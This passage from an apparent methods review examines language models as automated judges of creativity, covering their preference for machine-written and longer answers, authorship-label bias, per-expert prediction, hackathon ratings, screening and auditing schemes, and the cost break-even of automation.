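Having a model reason before it gives a rating made little difference or made the ratings worse. Across three models and both sets of pictures, the largest gain was .012 and the largest loss .075. The reasoning did contain information about the ratings, since another model that saw only the reasoning, with all digits removed, made guesses that correlated .82 with them. Orwig and Beaty take this as evidence that the reasoning doesn't merely rationalise a decision the model has already made. But a good rationalisation would also match its rating, so the test cannot settle the question.

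When Lyu and colleagues averaged six models' ratings, the average correlated .50 with human ratings, compared with .46 for the typical model and .52 for the best. Averaging therefore helps when a researcher doesn't know which model is best, but has little benefit otherwise.

The choice of model can matter more than any of these changes to the prompt. On the sketches, the gap between the best and worst models was .39, and GPT-5.4 Mini failed despite its respectable result on the generated images. The starting shape also mattered for some models. GLM-5v Turbo's correlation fell from .66 on one shape to .36 on another. A researcher should therefore try two or three current models on a small set of products from the actual task, with ratings from the intended kind of judge, and then test the chosen model and prompt on products that weren't used to choose them.

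## How much of the rating to give to a machine

An automated judge that correlates well with a panel may still be a poor choice for scoring the rest of a collection. A researcher first has to check for biases that the correlation does not show, then decide whether one average score per product is enough, and then choose which ratings to leave to experts.

### A preference for machine-written answers

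In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, 81 psychology students had three minutes per object to name unusual uses for a shoe and a fork. ChatGPT-4o did the same task in 81 separate chats and produced 3,548 of the 4,813 answers. Two trained university students rated each answer's originality from 1 to 5 without knowing where it came from. OCSAI, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o also scored the answers, and the researchers split the human participants into a more original and a less original half.

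| Answers | Human raters | OCSAI | CLAUS | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, in full | 1.99 | 2.87 | 3.31 | 3.49 |
| More original students, in full | 2.11 | 2.70 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| Less original students, in full | 1.96 | 2.62 | 2.96 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT-4o, core idea only | Not rated | 2.77 | 3.02 | 2.06 |
| More original students, core idea only | Not rated | 2.80 | 3.10 | 2.78 |
| Less original students, core idea only | Not rated | 2.46 | 2.95 | 2.04 |

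The human raters ranked ChatGPT's full answers between those of the two student groups, while all three automated judges ranked them first. OCSAI's scores correlated .59 with the human ratings for the students' answers but .28 for all the answers together, so a researcher who tested it only on human work would not have seen this disagreement. Both correlations are hard to interpret because 94% of the human ratings were a 2.

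The researchers then cut each answer down to its core idea, and all three automated judges gave the more original students the highest average. OCSAI's margin was small enough that it could be due to chance. The paper concludes that the preference for machine answers disappeared.

That conclusion is too strong. The researchers split the students separately for each judge, using that judge's own scores, so the "more original" half was simply the half that judge had rated higher. Comparing ChatGPT with the midpoint of the two halves is fairer. On that comparison, ChatGPT's lead in OCSAI's scores shrinks from .21 points to .14, but its lead in CLAUS's scores falls from almost .3 to zero. When ChatGPT is the judge, its own answers go from .77 points ahead of the students' to .35 behind.

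The usual name for this bias, "self-preference", is also slightly misleading, because CLAUS favoured the answers too, although it is a different kind of model and wrote none of them.

### Length and detail

Elaboration, the amount of detail in an answer, is traditionally measured separately from originality. But people with good ideas may also describe them more fully, so a model trained on human ratings can learn to give higher scores for the detail itself. ChatGPT also adds detail to ordinary ideas. In an earlier study, it expanded the core idea of a "Portable Zen Garden" by suggesting filling a shoe with sand and pebbles and adding a rake made of toothpicks.

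Researchers disagree about how much of the machine's advantage comes from such detail. In an experiment by Min Tang and colleagues, people worked with another person, ChatGPT or Google Search. Human judges rated the pairs of people higher for divergent thinking, according to BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows*. OCSAI instead gave higher scores to the people who had used ChatGPT, though their advantage shrank significantly when the researchers controlled for the number of characters. But when Vikram Arora and colleagues gave OCSAI only the core ideas of machine-written answers, it still scored them above students' answers.

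In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban made the answers of seven language models less wordy while keeping the ideas. On four automated measures, the models' median advantage over 30 people fell from 1.46 standard deviations to 0.80, so style accounted for a little under half of the advantage.

Rewording an answer mainly changes its style, while cutting it to a few words can also remove the part that makes the idea work. A good test would have the panel rate the original and altered versions of a random sample of answers, with different judges for each version. If shortening lowers the machine's scores much more than the experts', the machine's scores depend too much on detail.

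The other common approach is to adjust the scores statistically. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), creativity scores correlated .178 with word count, so the researchers removed the part of each score that word count predicted. This can remove too much, because a longer story may really be more creative.

A safer adjustment removes only the credit for length that the panel did not give. Suppose each extra word adds .010 points to the machine's score and .006 to the panel's, with both on the same scale. The machine's excess is .004 points per word, so a story 100 words longer than average should lose .4 points rather than a full point. A researcher can estimate the excess by subtracting the panel's scores from the machine's and checking how the difference changes with length. But if the experts overrate long stories, this adjustment will keep their bias.

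### The same preference in stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compared 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit with 100 by five language models. A sixth model, Llama 3.3, judged the stories without being told who had written them. It gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. A group of 115 people gave averages of 3.27 and 3.16, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

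Llama gave every machine-written story the top score, so it could not rank them by creativity. Across all the stories, its creativity scores most closely followed its scores for elaboration, while people's creativity scores followed qualities such as novelty and surprise. This fits the explanation based on detail. But the study is a weak test of how well Llama can rank individual stories, because the human and machine stories answered different prompts and each story had only about two human ratings.

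A judge may also prefer machine writing because it is better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that this makes a model's bias towards its own text hard to separate from a real difference in quality. Moon and colleagues used the same automated scorers for people's and models' work to allow direct comparison, but the comparison is fair only if the scorers favour neither. Checking this requires ratings from people who don't know who wrote what.

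Authorship labels can bias a machine towards text it is told a human wrote. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and several language models compared literary texts, some with false labels. Both groups favoured text labelled as human-written, and the effect was 2.5 times as strong in the models. Researchers should therefore remove authorship labels before a machine scores the texts, as they would for a human panel.

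### When one average score is not enough

Averaging the judges' ratings hides their disagreement, which some users, such as editors, may want to see. A model could in principle predict each expert's rating instead of the average.

Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, tried this with 48 stories, 12 from the *New Yorker* and 36 by language models. Three judges from a pool of ten creative writing experts read each story, answered yes or no to five questions, such as whether it avoided clichés, and explained each answer. This produced 720 answers.

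The method has two stages:

1. A language model makes two predictions of an expert's answer. For one it sees the story, the question and the expert's number, and for the other it sees the expert's written explanation instead of the number. The difference between the predictions is the "curiosity score". In training, the model also learns to identify which expert wrote each explanation.
2. A second model receives the story, the question and the curiosity score, and predicts yes or no.

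The researchers compared this with an ordinary classifier that used only the story, the question and the expert's number. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the experts' answers in the main test.

| Model size | With curiosity score | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | .52 | .59 |
| 1.5 billion | .59 | .60 |
| 3 billion | .54 | .48 |
| 7 billion | .61 | .44 |

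GPT-5 reached only .24 when prompted with one example from the same expert. The curiosity score improved on the ordinary classifier for the two larger models but not the two smaller.

Answering yes for every *New Yorker* story and no for all the others would match the experts about as well as the best of these models does. Judging by the published pass rates, experts answered yes about 78% of the time for *New Yorker* stories and 14% of the time for machine-written ones. The rule's answers would therefore correlate about .60 with the experts' answers, without using any information about the individual experts. The models may have learned little more than to recognise professional writing.

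Another problem with the curiosity score is that its formula uses the expert's explanation, which nearly reveals the answer when the expert complains of clichés. If the method needs that explanation for each new story, it doesn't save the expert any work. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also number the experts only from 1 to 3, although ten took part, so one number may stand for several people.

A better test would measure how well a model predicts each expert's departures from the panel average on new stories. Until a model passes it, researchers who care about disagreement should keep the human ratings separate. Training a model for each judge is worth considering only if the split-panel check described earlier shows that the disagreement is more than noise.

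### A field case: hackathon projects

Hackathons are short events at which teams build prototypes. *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (Falk, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used four small language models to rate the novelty and usefulness of 21,318 projects from their written descriptions. Two people with experience of organising and judging hackathons rated 30 of the projects.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With scores grouped as 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, the two human raters reached .53 for usefulness but only .18 for novelty. Two of the models, Llama and Prometheus, reached .59 with each other for novelty. Because the human raters barely agreed about novelty, the study has no reliable standard for testing the models on it. Even with such a standard, 30 projects would be too few for a precise test.

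The scores have practical problems. One model, Gemma, gave about 80% of projects a 3 for novelty, so an organiser could not use its scores to pick out the best tenth. Llama attributed "some originality" to a project whose description was almost empty. Novelty also depends on when a project was made, and a model may rate an old project as unoriginal because others have since copied its idea.

Falk and colleagues therefore recommend using models to support human judges. Both raters found Prometheus's written comments representative of the projects and useful to an expert. This is a reason to show them to judges, but in a study that follows the Consensual Assessment Technique, judges should see such comments only after submitting their scores.

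### Screening, adding a judge or auditing

A machine can screen products so that experts rate only the most promising ones. Lyu and colleagues suggest this for early scientific proposals, where a model might give less weight than people do to the proposer's status. However, the machine could discard products the experts would have rated highly. The table shows what share of the panel's top tenth the machine would discard, assuming both sets of scores are normally distributed.

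| Correlation between machine and panel | Machine discards half | Machine discards four fifths |
|---|---|---|
| .60 | 10% | 40% |
| .80 | 2% | 21% |

Screening by machine is therefore reasonable for removing the weakest half of the products, but risky for drawing up a shortlist. Losses could be higher than these if the machine is least accurate on the most original work, as several trained scorers are. Experts should also rate a random sample of the discarded products.

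A researcher can also use the machine as one judge among several. Three people with a single-judge reliability of .50 have a combined reliability of .75. Adding an automated judge as good as a fourth person, with independent errors, would raise this to .80. Before averaging the scores, the researcher should make sure the machine's have about the same spread as the human judges'. Otherwise a model like Gemma, which gives nearly everything a 3, will have little effect on the average, while one that uses the whole scale may have too much. The researcher should also report the human average separately, so that readers can see how much the machine's scores changed the result.

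For large collections, the machine can score everything while experts rate a random sample as a check. If the machine badly misjudges 5% of products, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one misjudged product. *Beyond Cognitive Support* used a related arrangement, in which a language model scored students' problem-solving under expert supervision. Reports of such arrangements are most informative when they state how many scores the experts checked and how many they changed.

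An audit can also correct a comparison between groups. Suppose a machine scores stories an average of .30 points higher when their writers were promised a prize than when they were not. Experts audit 50 stories from each group. On average, they score the prize group's stories .15 below the machine's scores and the other group's .10 above them. The corrected difference is .30 − .15 − .10 = .05, so most of the apparent effect came from the machine's scoring.

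This correction is imprecise with small samples. If the gaps between expert and machine scores have a standard deviation of .6, the 95% confidence interval around .05 runs from about −.19 to .29, before allowing for other errors. An audit of this size can therefore reveal a large bias but not measure a small effect.

### When automation pays

Suppose a panel costs €2 per product, as the Strasbourg panel did. The researcher needs 200 panel-rated products to validate the machine, spends €300 on setup and pays €0.01 per machine score. The panel ratings for validation then cost €400, and the break-even point is:

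(setup + validation) / (panel cost − machine cost) = (300 + 400) / (2 − 0.01) = 351.8

Automation is therefore cheaper for collections of 352 products or more. The 200 validation products can be part of the collection, since the researcher can use their panel ratings as final scores.

The hackathon study provides a real workload for checking the assumed machine price. Its four models used 109 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time for 21,318 projects, or about 18 seconds per project. At that rate, one cent per project works out to €1.96 per GPU hour. Even at €10 per hour, the cost would be about five cents per project, and the break-even point would rise only to 360.

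Commercial providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At €1 per million tokens read and €5 per million written, a 1,000-token prompt and a 20-token reply would cost €0.0011. But *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* used 33 requests per story, because Llama scored 11 qualities separately, three times each. At one cent per request, these would cost €0.33 per story and raise the break-even point to 420.

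How the work is divided between the judges and the machine matters more than the machine's price. The next table assumes the original one-cent price, validation products from the same collection, and four judges who each earn a quarter of the panel's fee.

| After validation | Human cost per remaining product | Break-even collection |
|---|---|---|
| Machine replaces the panel | €0 | 352 |
| Machine scores everything, panel audits a tenth | €0.20 | 369 |
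| Machine screens, panel rates half | €1 | 506 |
| Machine replaces one of four judges | €1.50 | 817 |

A regular audit is cheap protection because it raises the break-even point by only 17 products. Replacing a single judge with a machine saves little money. Adding a machine to a full panel saves none, so the only reason to add one is to improve the scores.

These figures hold only if the machine passes its test. If it fails, the panel has to rate everything and the researcher has lost €302, which is the setup cost plus €2 for scoring the validation products. If the machine has an even chance of failing, full automation is worth trying on cost alone only when the collection has at least about 504 products.

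The researcher has to pay for validation again with each new task, because a machine that judges short stories well may judge poems badly. Even if the researcher can reuse the setup, automation saves money on the second task only if there are at least 202 products to rate. With 300 products it would save €197. For a series of small tasks, having the panel rate everything is cheaper.

A new model version also needs testing. Lyu and colleagues warn against treating different models as interchangeable, and an update can change scores even when the prompt stays the same. If the task is the same and the old validation products are still suitable, the new version can score them again for €2. If the researcher has published those products or used them to choose the prompt, new panel ratings will cost another €400. One revalidation with new panel ratings raises the original break-even point from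 352 products to 553, and two raise it to 754.
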